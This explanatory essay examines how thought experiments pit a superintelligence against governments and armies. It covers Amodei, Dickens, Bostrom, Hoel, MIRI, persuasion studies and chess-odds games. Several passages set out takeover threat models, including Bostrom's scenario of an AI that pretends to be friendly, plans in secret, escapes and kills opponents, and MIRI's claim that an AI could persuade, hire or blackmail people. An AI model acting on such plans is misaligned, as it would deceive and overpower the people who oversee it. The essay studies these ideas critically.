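# Thought Experiments That Set a Superintelligence against Human Institutions, and What They Can Forecast

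## What these thought experiments are and what they are made of

People who think about the political effects of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often imagine a contest between a mind, or a population of minds, far cleverer than any human, and human institutions such as governments, armies, courts, markets or public agencies. They work through what each side would do and conclude that one of them prevails. Nobody has observed such a contest, so whoever describes one has to supply every detail, including how clever the mind is, what it controls at the start, and how quickly a legislature or a general reacts.

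In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, asks readers to suppose that a literal "country of geniuses" appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. The country represents millions of copies of an AI model working in a datacenter. It has 50 million inhabitants, each much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, and it takes ten cognitive actions for every one the rest of the world takes. The reader, as national security adviser to a major state, must decide what to worry about. Amodei lists five possibilities. The country might be hostile, terrorists might hire its inhabitants, or a dictator or rogue company might own it and use it to dominate everyone else. It might also cause mass unemployment through peaceful trade, or set off changes so fast that they destabilise the world in some less direct way. He concludes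 that a competent official would probably call this the most serious national security threat in a century, possibly ever, though he thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reprinted the question under the label of AI with nation-state power, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), writing in Fortune, presented the essay as a call to US policymakers and industry to wake up.

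Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, describes a smaller scenario in *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (2026). DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, builds the first artificial superintelligence (ASI), and the head of the training programme decides to seize power. If the president sends the military to capture the datacenters, the ASI defeats it. If Congress orders DARPA to give up control, DARPA refuses, and Congress has even less recourse than the president. Dickens concludes that liberal democracy would survive only if whoever controls the ASI allowed it to. He expects a global dictatorship by default, whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds ASI first, and even if the system is "aligned", meaning roughly that it wants what its makers intended. He says this could be avoided if AI progresses slowly while control over it stays widely spread,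 or if the ASI itself protects liberal democracy, but he expects neither by default.

Other writers favor the institutions. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *Liberalism Forever* that the literature on such catastrophes underestimates the institutional dynamics that have let liberal societies outlast earlier predictions of crisis. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has argued that the superintelligence must lose. People who imagine much the same contest therefore reach opposite verdicts, and the difference must come from their assumptions.

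### Terms

A **superintelligence** is a hypothetical mind that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This is a higher standard than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Their report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, comes from the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, and language models wrote most of its first draft under human direction. An **institution** is a lasting arrangement of people, rules and resources, such as a state, court, regulator, army, firm or market. By this definition DARPA and Congress are both institutions, and Dickens describes a fight among institutions in which one has the superintelligence on its side.

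A **thought experiment** is an imagined case in which the author lays down some facts and draws a conclusion without observing anything new. A fact laid down without argument is a **stipulation**. A **scenario** is a sequence of imagined events leading from a starting point to an outcome. The two often go together, but a thought experiment can contain hardly any scenario. In Amodei's, the country materialises and he asks the adviser for a judgement before anything else has happened.

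**Takeover** is an outcome in which an AI system gains control that human institutions can no longer reverse. The DARPA story does not end in takeover, because a human gives the orders throughout. Amodei also separates the two cases, listing a hostile country as one worry and a dictator who owns an obedient country as another. The distinction affects which evidence counts. To support the claim that an ASI could beat an army, Dickens cites works arguing that a *misaligned* ASI could defeat humanity, and says the arguments are the same in both cases. That may well be right for the battle itself, but the steps before it differ a good deal. A rogue system has to get past its own developers, while a rogue programme head has to keep hundreds of colleagues loyal, or at least quiet.

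### The five parts

Every thought experiment of this kind has a mind with stipulated powers, a starting position, assumptions about how institutions behave, a story that connects them, and a verdict. Here is what each of these is in the two examples.

| Part | Amodei | Dickens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mind | 50 million people, each abler than any Nobel laureate, with a tenfold advantage in speed | An ASI able to defeat any opposition |
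| Starting position | The country appears complete, in about 2027 | One agency has an ASI; no rival with one appears in the story |
| Institutions | A major state with a competent adviser | President and Congress give orders; the agency's staff follow their chief (unstated) |
| Story | Almost none: a list of things that could go wrong | Two attempts to stop the agency, both of which fail |
| Verdict | Perhaps the gravest security threat ever, but one that people can overcome | Global dictatorship "by strong default" |

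Breaking a contest into these parts makes it easier to see where people disagree. Readers who replied to *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* on two discussion forums mostly accepted some parts and rejected others. One asked what kind of superintelligence Dickens meant. This reader thought a god-like system, with capabilities far exceeding the yearly output and total resources of the United States, was 5 to 15 years away even on aggressive assumptions, which leaves democracies time to adapt. If the system is little more than a country of geniuses in a datacenter, it still depends on its host country for energy and labour. The same reader disputed the starting position because dozens of serious developers in rival jurisdictions are racing at once, and another expected people in government to see DARPA getting close and step in first. Others questioned how the institutions would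 behave, arguing that staff defect, leak and sabotage when their superiors grab power illegitimately. One commenter thought that DARPA, given its culture, would probably hand control to the government voluntarily.

Dickens answered that DARPA was an arbitrary stand-in for whoever builds ASI first. This is a fair reply to objections about one agency's culture. It answers the other objections less well, because that builder will also have employees, an electricity supplier and competitors, and the thought experiment must include some assumption about how they behave.

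Every thought experiment has to stipulate something, but readers should be able to tell its stipulations from its findings. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* states openly that it explores a default path on which government is slow and incompetent. In another essay, Amodei observes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses. This is hard to dispute as a remark about the usual pace of legislation. But using it in a contest between AI and government assumes that Congress would keep that pace even after the country of geniuses had appeared, and that assumption needs a separate argument.

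Some stipulations do not affect a thought experiment's conclusion. Amodei gives his AI a speed of roughly 10 to 100 times human speed when he defines it, says "hundreds of times faster" when he introduces the contest, and then settles on ten actions for every human one. An adviser would be alarmed at any of these speeds, so the verdict does not depend on the number, though the number might matter a great deal to whether an army could react in time.

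### What a verdict is for

Authors use their verdicts to illustrate an idea, to show that an outcome is possible, or to say how likely it is. Governments want an estimate of likelihood when they compare threats, and members of the public have to supply one when they answer a poll on a hostile superintelligence.

An example without AI shows why a thought experiment can illustrate an idea well and make a good case that something could happen without showing how likely it is. In 1945 J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. In an imagined version of events, he keeps the bombs and tells Washington that he will use one unless the government gives him power. The story illustrates well how a new weapon can shift power from elected officials to technicians. It also makes a decent case that this could happen, because it would break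 no law of nature and very few people understood the weapon. But to estimate how likely it was, we would need to know how often the heads of weapons programmes want to rule, whether the physicists would have gone along, and how Oppenheimer could have got round the army, which ran the project. The story includes none of this information, and it would be the same whether the chance were one in ten or one in a million.

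One reply to *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* points out that Oppenheimer did not take over. This is weak evidence because it is a single case and because an ASI, unlike a bomb, is assumed to be able to plan a coup or defend the laboratory that made it.

Authors easily move from one use to another. Amodei warns near the start of his essay that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood," but later writes that his AI country, if it chose to, would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world." That is a statement of likelihood, specifically a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. He puts most of the doubt on the condition, whether AI systems would ever choose to take over, and gives little support for the "fairly good shot" itself. He recalls that people feared world domination by Nazi Germany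 and the Soviet Union, and infers that the same is *possible* for a much smarter country. To the objection that the geniuses have no bodies, he replies that they could take over existing robots or build new ones, and that people already act on behalf of others whom they have never met. These arguments are reasonable, but they address whether a takeover could happen rather than how likely it is.

"By strong default" also expresses a likelihood, though without a number. Dickens says explicitly that he does not claim ASI *will* end liberal democracy. ECPS's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* reports that Tom Davidson, who models how AI might speed up its own development, sees "perhaps around a 50 percent chance within the next five years" of an intelligence explosion, a burst of AI progress that packs decades of technological development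 into a few years. That estimate is for the arrival of something like the imagined mind, and it gives no probability for what would happen in a conflict between that mind and an army or a parliament.

The word "plausible" makes the slide harder to notice, because people who study scenarios use it in different senses. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on scenario planning, first defines a scenario as plausible if it can occur, then adds that every action must serve a goal of the character taking it, every event must connect causally to the rest, and the plot must not run in loops. A well-made thriller meets these conditions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) bases plausibility on the quality of the evidence and the direction in which it points, a test most thrillers would fail. Readers therefore need to know which sense is meant when someone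 calls a takeover scenario "plausible".

Evidence for one step can also be mistaken for evidence about the outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) examines this problem for catastrophes that spread through infrastructure. Research on accidents supports the claim that a local failure can spread, but it does not establish the much stronger claim that humanity could never recover. The DARPA story has a similar gap. The verdict is about a dictatorship over the whole world, but even a proof that an ASI could beat the US military would not establish that it could then govern the United States.

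Possibility claims are still useful. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of September 11 without first agreeing on the odds. The planners choose contingencies that are plausible and consequential and that require preparation, and Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI the same way. Amodei's imaginary adviser is in the same position and would be right to start planning based on a possibility alone. But the adviser would need probabilities to divide a budget between the AI country and everything else.

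### Which powers are still hypothetical

By October 2026, parts of the imagined mind exist. At the start of the year, Amodei wrote that models were making progress on unsolved mathematical problems and that some of the strongest engineers he knew had handed over almost all their coding to AI. The research organisation METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Sarma and colleagues cite its December 2025 result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly five hours. By May 2026, METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Amodei's definition calls for tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and METR's measurements cover that range only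 up to about two working days. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, a figure based on ratings Anthropic made with its own models. Nobody has shown a system that beats the best humans at nearly everything, or millions of copies that pursue a common plan for weeks without human help. The whole DARPA story depends on the power to defeat an army, which is still only an assumption.

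## How the imagined mind is defined

A writer who gives the mind enough power, as Dickens does in the DARPA story, has already decided who wins, so readers learn nothing about armies from the contest. Most writers start more carefully by defining a mind that is very good at thinking, but by the time they reach a conclusion, they are assuming it can achieve anything it wants.

### Bostrom's superpowers

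Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms humans in virtually all domains. The definition concerns only thinking ability, so a mind could meet it while confined and isolated, with no money, weapons or allies.

Later in the book Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to that chapter, summarises them:

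- Intelligence amplification: making itself smarter
- Strategizing: reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- Social manipulation: winning support and escaping human control
- Hacking: stealing hardware, money and infrastructure
- Technology research: creating military force, surveillance or space transport
- Economic productivity: earning money to spend on the takeover

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. This is a much higher standard than beating the best human. A mind that out-plans the best living strategist could still lose to thousands of staff officers and diplomats working together, whereas one with the strategizing superpower can, by definition, out-plan all of them combined.

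Several of the six superpowers also describe success against people who resist. An author who gives an AI a superpower in overcoming opposition has gone from assuming that it is better at thinking to assuming that it can achieve anything, so it makes little sense to then ask whether the opposition could win.

Bostrom argues for the change. According to *Superintelligence 8*, he accepts that different AIs might have very different skills, but suggests that one with strong AI research skills could use them to build others, such as social skills. Readers can examine that argument and reject it. They have no such argument to examine when someone introduces a superintelligence as a mind that beats humans at cognitive tasks and then gives it all six superpowers without comment.

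*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds some of this looseness in the book itself. It says the book uses three conceptions of intelligence, including the ability to do most human cognitive tasks and a quantity measurable on a single scale. The single-scale conception makes it tempting to rank a mouse, a human and a superintelligence and assume that a higher position means more power.

*Superintelligence 5*, another guide from the same reading group, describes several forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguishes. One consists of many smaller intellects and does best at work that they can split up and do in parallel. Amodei's country of 50 million is mostly of this form. Another can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice. Bostrom thinks each form could ultimately produce the others, so all of them have the same "indirect reach". But "ultimately" might mean a week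 or thirty years, and a government could do much more in thirty years than in a week.

All of this assumes that greater intelligence brings greater power. In a short essay, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) called human brain power arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. If he is right, adding brain power would speed up that development. According to the publisher's summary of his book of the same title (2016 edition), humans dominate other animals because of their brains, the fate of gorillas now depends on us, and a machine that surpassed our brains could likewise become extremely powerful.

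The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to this step in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes. He noted that a much larger growth in brain size before humans appeared had brought no comparable power. Bostrom compares the gap between a supercomputer and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse, and Davis asks what follows if it is more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. One reader of the guide pointed out that people 20,000 years ago had roughly our intelligence but very little of our power, and credited the difference to accumulated knowledge. Another replied that Stone Age people had already spread over the whole planet, which chimpanzees never did. Both seem right, and together they suggest that intelligence brings some power quickly, though most of it comes slowly.

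### How to find the hidden premises

John Norton argues in *On Thought Experiments* (2004) that thought experiments in science are ordinary arguments in picturesque form. In his view, whatever we learn from them comes from their premises, some of which are unstated. He supports this with examples of thought experiments that go wrong.

In one of them, we cut a long rod out of a metal plate and send it drifting at an angle towards the slot it left behind. According to special relativity, moving objects shrink along their direction of motion. In the plate's frame of reference, the rod has shrunk, so it passes through the slot. In the rod's frame, the slot has shrunk, so the rod cannot pass. This contradiction seems to show that moving objects do not really shrink. Norton rewrites the argument as numbered premises and finds that it depends on a false, unstated premise that the situation is the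 same in both frames, with the rod and the slot parallel in each. The change of frame also rotates them, and the rod gets through at a tilt.

Contests between a superintelligence and human institutions also come in pairs that reach opposite conclusions, so the same treatment should help. Written out, the usual argument is that the superintelligence is better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and whoever is better at cognitive tasks wins conflicts, so the superintelligence wins. The conclusion depends mostly on the second premise, which rarely appears in the story.

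Some philosophers think Norton goes too far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) reports the objection that he does not explain where the premises come from, and that we might need the thought experiment to find them. This may be true, but the premises still need to be examined afterwards.

The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes complained in 1988 that authors often fail to supply the background conditions of their thought experiments. She was criticizing stories about personal identity, such as one in which people split like amoebas. She said that we would not know what to say about such people because the story leaves out too much of their world. She also wanted to rule out thought experiments that break known laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects that rule, since physicists learn a good deal by asking what would happen if gravity fell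 off with the cube of distance, but it agrees that more relevant detail makes a better thought experiment. A superintelligence breaks no known law, so only the first complaint applies to it. Few of the stories specify what the mind knows about the particular general it is up against, how often it can observe him, or by what means.

Daniel Dennett called such thought experiments "intuition pumps" and advised readers to change each detail and see whether the conclusion still holds. He did this with Frank Jackson's story about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has only ever seen black, white and grey. In Jackson's version, Mary sees a red tomato and learns something new, from which he concluded that there must be more to experience than physics. Dennett gives her a bright blue banana instead. She immediately recognises the trick, because she knows that bananas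 are yellow and knows enough about colour perception to tell that this one is not. Dennett's version seems about as plausible as Jackson's and supports the opposite conclusion.

Bostrom's own takeover scenario, as *Superintelligence 8* outlines it, is a good one to test. Researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. It becomes the main force behind its own improvement and perhaps acquires whichever superpowers it lacked. It plans in secret, pretends to be friendly and escapes if it has to. Then it acts openly, perhaps killing everyone at the start to remove opposition. Here is what happens when we change the settings one at a time:

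- **The AI's goal.** Suppose it wants to be the best chess player in the world instead of making paper clips. The verdict stays the same. Norton makes a similar point about Newton's thought experiment with a spinning bucket of water, which works equally well with a wooden or a leather bucket.
- **One missing superpower.** Without hacking, the AI can still pay or persuade people who hack. The verdict probably survives.
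- **The comparison.** Suppose the AI beats the best human at each skill, but not the whole of civilisation. It might still win, but the story no longer shows that it would. We would need to know how many people oppose it and what each side has.
- **Rivals.** Suppose three other AIs are nearly as good. They belong to "the rest of civilisation", so the first AI has no superpowers by Bostrom's definition, and the verdict fails unless the four cooperate.
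- **Speed.** If the self-improvement takes fifteen years, people have time to notice, and competitors have time to catch up. The verdict becomes very uncertain.
- **Secrecy.** If people discover the plan after the AI has all its superpowers, it makes little difference. If they discover it a year earlier, they may be able to switch the AI off.

So the verdict depends mainly on the size of the AI's lead and how quickly it gained it, and hardly at all on its goals. Erik Hoel has complained that authors write the mind as the hero of a story, and secrecy that lasts until the final act is a familiar plot device.

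### Cegłowski's objections and MIRI's reply

In October 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk against Bostrom's argument and published the talk as *Superintelligence* (2016) on his site, Idle Words. He made eleven objections to the argument and about as many to its effects on people who believe it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on making advanced AI safe, answered all of them in 2017 in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. Five of the objections concern what a clever mind can get done.

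Cegłowski compares an AI on a server to Stephen Hawking with a cat that does not want to get into its carrier. Hawking was brilliant, but he could not talk the cat in. Cegłowski says the AI would have the same problem with people, since it has no body and may be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat. MIRI replies that an internet connection is enough in a modern economy, because an AI could trade stocks, make phone calls, rent computers or hire someone on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to deal with the cat. MIRI also points out that people, unlike cats, act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so an AI could persuade, hire or blackmail us through text alone. MIRI's argument seems stronger, although the AI does need money and somebody willing to take the job.

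**Einstein's cat.** Cegłowski imagines a burly Einstein trying to get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Einstein could use force, but then his intelligence would not help him, and the cat might do quite well. MIRI answers that he would not need force if he had time to train the cat with rewards. That is true, so the result depends on how much time he has.

In the 1930s the Australian army sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus that were damaging farms, but the birds scattered and the army failed. MIRI replies that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, then with traps and poison, and now also have birth control for them. MIRI thinks we could probably engineer a disease that killed every rat if we did not fear the side effects. But people were already far cleverer than rats when they had only clubs, and most cities still have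 rats. The example supports MIRI's claim that the more intelligent side gains over time, but gives little reason to expect a quick victory.

**Childhood.** Intelligent creatures need years of contact with the world before they can do much, and Cegłowski doubts that an AI could shorten this greatly, because it would have to learn from people at human speed. MIRI replies that a system trained on one year of data from Britain's National Health Service would gain about 50,000 years of medical experience. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, sees 100,000 in 20 years, and roughly that many people deal with the NHS every 3.6 hours. Training on data works well where records exist, but there are none of how a parliament behaves when a superintelligence threatens it.

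In the American television comedy *Gilligan's Island*, the castaways include a brilliant professor, yet they cannot build a boat. Cegłowski takes this to show that intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation, and adds that Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a chip on a desert island. MIRI asks us to imagine a server farm with an Einstein on every blade and enough of them in one rack to fill several villages. They share each insight immediately and start with everything humanity knows. This supplies colleagues and knowledge but not a factory. The stranded designers already know how to design chips, and a million copies of them on the same island would still have no machines for making chips.

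The other six objections mostly concern whether such a mind will exist and what it would want.

| Objection | MIRI's reply |
| --- | --- |
| "Intelligence" is too vague, and more of it might come at a crippling cost | The argument works without the word: some problem-solving skills are general, and they help in conflicts |
| People cannot build a secure webcam, let alone a flawless moral code at the first attempt | So do not attempt it; give AI systems limited tasks and designs that tolerate mistakes |
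| A complex mind would have complex motives and might just write poems about paper clips | A company can be very complex and still pursue one simple goal |
| AI improves through more data, with nothing in it to redesign repeatedly | Perhaps, but safety research is worth starting even if superintelligence is far off |
| A brilliant roommate did nothing but play video games | Firms profit from AI that does more, and "maximise" is easier to specify than laziness |
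| Nobody becomes a great neurosurgeon by operating on their own brain | Software can patch itself and restart, or build a copy |

Events since 2016 have weakened Cegłowski's objections about data and brain surgery. The AI-led research that Anthropic reports is at least part of the process he doubted.

He also compared belief in superintelligence to religion, because the AI has the attributes of God, including omnipotence and omniscience. MIRI replied that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that we tell them apart by their arguments and results. The comparison is not very persuasive as a criticism of the whole field, but it fits thought experiments in which the author never mentions anything the mind cannot do.

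MIRI ends by listing the premises that would change its mind if they were false. One is that, other things being equal, more computational ability leads to more power. Another is that an AI could use this ability to improve itself, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years. The qualification "other things being equal" matters because in most of these contests the human institutions start with control of the armies and the banks.

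### How far ahead a mind can see

Many takeover stories need the mind to predict how people will react, and then how others will react to them. Some systems limit how far ahead anyone can do this. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Call the error in the starting data δ, and the error at which a forecast becomes useless Δ. If errors grow at a rate λ, the error after time t is δ multiplied by e^(λt), and the forecast stays useful for

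t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Because of the logarithm, large improvements in the data extend the forecast only slightly. Suppose errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. Data a thousand times better adds (1/0.35) × ln(1,000), or about twenty days, and data a million times better adds about forty. To forecast a full year ahead, the starting error would have to be around 10^55 times smaller than the tolerable error.

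A cleverer forecaster could improve its forecasts by finding better equations and inventing better instruments, but after that it could not reduce δ by thinking harder. Amodei lists this kind of unpredictability among the limits on what intelligence can do. The two-day figure is only an illustration, because errors about a government may not grow so regularly, and some parts of political life, such as the date of the next election, are easy to predict years ahead.

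The usual reply is that a mind can steer a system it cannot predict. A cyclist cannot predict where the wheel will be pointing in a minute but stays upright by making constant small corrections. The cat trainer in MIRI's reply does much the same. If an error doubles every two days, it grows by about 41% in one day, so a controller who acts daily only has to remove 30% of it each time to stop it growing. A controller who acts once a month faces an error that has grown more than 30,000-fold.

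A plan can also be designed to work whatever happens. An AI with copies in a hundred datacentres, for example, does not need to know which one the police will raid first.

Both replies are sound, but they require the author to give the mind more at the start of the story, because intelligence alone does not provide what they assume. Steering events requires frequent observation and the means to intervene, and a plan that works under many conditions requires spare resources. The objection from chaos is strongest against plots in which a forged letter in March leads to a resignation in June and a coup in October, with no chance to adjust along the way.

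### Persuasion, which researchers have measured

Social manipulation is among the superpowers with the best experimental evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy positions, chatted by text with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The median chat lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

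The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The AI still changed people's minds more than any of the human groups did.

| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | 132 | 8.2 |
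| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Compared only with the AI conversations in the same experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before this coaching and 4.1 after it, but their own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

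The AI tied with the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims were accurate. So the advantage seems to come from the volume of information, and there is little sign here that the AI understands people in a way humans cannot.

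In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus and 18 professional canvassers raised them by 6.6%.

The effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. A median of ten months after the conversation, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments re-rated their views. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

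In these results, the AI was more persuasive than the experts it faced, one conversation at a time. To meet Bostrom's threshold, it would have to be more persuasive than everyone else combined. Hackenburg and colleagues also list reasons the AI's lead might not hold when more is at stake. Their participants had agreed to take part and were talking to strangers, and the most they could lose was a pound. Outside a paid survey, an AI must first reach people and then hold their attention for a quarter of an hour.

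Persuading an institution is harder because several people usually have to agree. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. A generous assumption is that each of five board members who oppose a proposal would independently switch with that 48% probability. The AI would then win 46% of the time if three votes were enough, but 2.5% of the time if the board had to be unanimous. A human persuader with a 34% success rate would win 22% and 0.5% of the time, respectively. In this example, changing the voting rule matters more than replacing the human with the AI.

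Real board members also talk to each other, take advice and hear from the other side, which may have an AI as well. If months pass between the conversation and the vote, most of the persuasive effect may have faded, although an AI can repeat the conversation every week and nobody yet knows whether that would sustain the effect. All of these protections are weaker where one official can sign an order alone, because the AI has to persuade only that person and the effect has to last only until they sign.

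## Handicap games as a model of intelligence against resources

A superintelligence may start with far fewer resources than the people it faces. Chess players can test skill against resources as often as they like by playing with a handicap, or "odds", in which the stronger player gives up a piece before the game begins. Writers who expect a superintelligence to win and writers who expect it to lose both argue from chess, and engines have now played enough handicap games against humans to test some of their claims.

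### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what it meant to believe that the chess champion Garry Kasparov was better than an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky was too weak a player to predict either man's moves. In any position, he would have guessed the move that looked best to him, whichever man was playing. But he could predict that the game would end in one of the vast number of positions that count as a win for Kasparov.

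He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport in a strange city. He cannot tell which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he can predict that they will arrive. To predict that, he has to believe that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

Yudkowsky argues that we can predict that a skilled agent will succeed without predicting how. This is a good answer to people who dismiss takeover stories because nobody can say exactly how the AI would do it. Someone who cannot find Kasparov's winning move can still bet on Kasparov. But the bet relies on his record, which he built in games where both players started with the same sixteen pieces. In 2001 he gave up two pawns in each game of a match against Terence Chapman, a businessman of master strength, and won by only two games to one, with one draw. Yudkowsky's example of a friend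 who drives him to the airport by a route he cannot predict also assumes a resource, the friend's car.

### Hoel's no-win scenario

Erik Hoel argues in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* that the superintelligence has no car. He doubts that anyone could build a mind that is good at everything, because getting better at one kind of problem often means getting worse at another. He expects a "tangled bank" of specialised machines, each suited to its own niche, as a species is. For the sake of argument, though, he assumes a mind a hundred times smarter than a human at every kind of problem humans work on.

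He then complains that people treat such a mind like Doctor Who, the television hero who can think his way out of any trap. The Doctor can do this because the scriptwriters give every trap a way out. Many real problems have no shortcut for a cleverer mind to find, because the data are missing, the system is chaotic, or every method takes a very long time.

Hoel takes his examples from games. At ordinary chess, the best human players could at most hope for a draw against a superintelligence. If it has only its king and pawns, however, Hoel could trade off the pawns and beat it easily, even though he is out of practice. In StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight in real time, he concedes that the machine would win easily from an equal start. But if it had to start 30 seconds late, he thinks great human players would probably beat it consistently,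 because the game would run at the same speed even though the machine might think a hundred times faster. He adds that intelligence often matters less as strategy games get more complex, because noise makes prediction harder, and numbers, position and resources count for more. In his view, people overrate intelligence because they judge it in contests where everything else is equal.

Hoel's last game is Conquer the World. A lone agent starts with whatever it has and must subdue every nation without dying. Hoel compares this to playing StarCraft with one drone, a basic worker, against an opponent whose bases cover the whole map. He says no strategy wins this game consistently, and that a superintelligence would know this.

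The chess example is correct, and it refutes the view that enough intelligence wins from any position. The StarCraft example is a guess, since Hoel cites no games in which a machine started late. The argument about the world depends on the single drone, which he stipulates. He also stipulates that humanity plays as one side from the start. One of his readers noticed that the argument depends heavily on the word "consistently". Governments would want to know about a strategy that conquered the world one time in twenty, even though it would not win consistently.

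### What a piece is worth

Chess organisations rate players on the Elo scale. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. With D = 800, the power of ten is 0.01 and E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The weaker player can therefore expect about one point from every hundred games. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, puts a beginner at around 1000, Magnus Carlsen's record human rating at 2882 and the best engines above 3600. On those figures an engine would score about 0.98 per game against Carlsen at his peak.

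Yudkowsky used chess again in a 2025 parable. Mr. Humman, who considers himself one of his town's "top-tier" players, gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master, whose title implies a rating of at least 2400. A young woman called Tessa replies that he would need a rating of 2330 for that, which is consistent with the rating formula, since a player rated 70 points below an opponent has an expected score of 0.4. Humman loses, blames luck and offers to become the master's playing partner, reasoning that two heads must be better than one. Later he tells Tessa that nothing could be truly smarter than a human, just as nobody is truly better at chess than he is, and two mosquito-sized robots then kill them both.

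The parable is a good reply to people who deny that one mind can be much more able than another. It does little to answer Hoel, who grants the difference in ability but takes away the stronger player's pieces. The parable stipulates the robots without explaining how a superintelligence would come to own any.

In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, the blogger titotal, whose chess rating was about 1100, tried to measure the value of the pieces. In an even game against the engine Stockfish, titotal's estimated chance of winning was 1 in 1.3 million. When Stockfish played without a rook, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and 30 more to win. Without its queen, Stockfish could not reliably beat titotal. Titotal concludes that people cannot assume an AI would be clever enough to find a plan that overcomes any lack of resources, because the same reasoning would have predicted a certain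 win for Stockfish in these handicap games.

But Stockfish is a poor engine for odds games against humans. It looks for the best move against perfect replies, and when it is a rook down, perfect replies beat every move it has, so it has no particular tendency to choose the moves most likely to confuse a human. Several programmers, working independently of the Leela Chess Zero project, have adapted its open-source engine and networks to make bots for odds games. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the bots using rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random can't be exploited, but a player who has spotted a pattern in the opponent's choices can win more often. Similarly, the bots play moves that a perfect opponent would punish but a human often will not. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* writes, with some uncertainty, that developers trained the bots against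 networks that imitate human play, and that changes to the bots had added hundreds of Elo points in about a year.

Results at knight odds have changed a great deal as a result:

| Date | Engine | Opponent | Human's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | Rybka | John Meyer, FIDE Master (two titles below grandmaster) | 4–0 |
| 2020 | Komodo | David Smerdon, grandmaster | 5–1 |
| March 2024 | Leela | David Navara, grandmaster | 7–3 |
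| December 2024 | Leela | Awonder Liang, grandmaster | 4.5–9.5 |
| May 2025 | Leela | Hikaru Nakamura, among the world's best | 2–14 |

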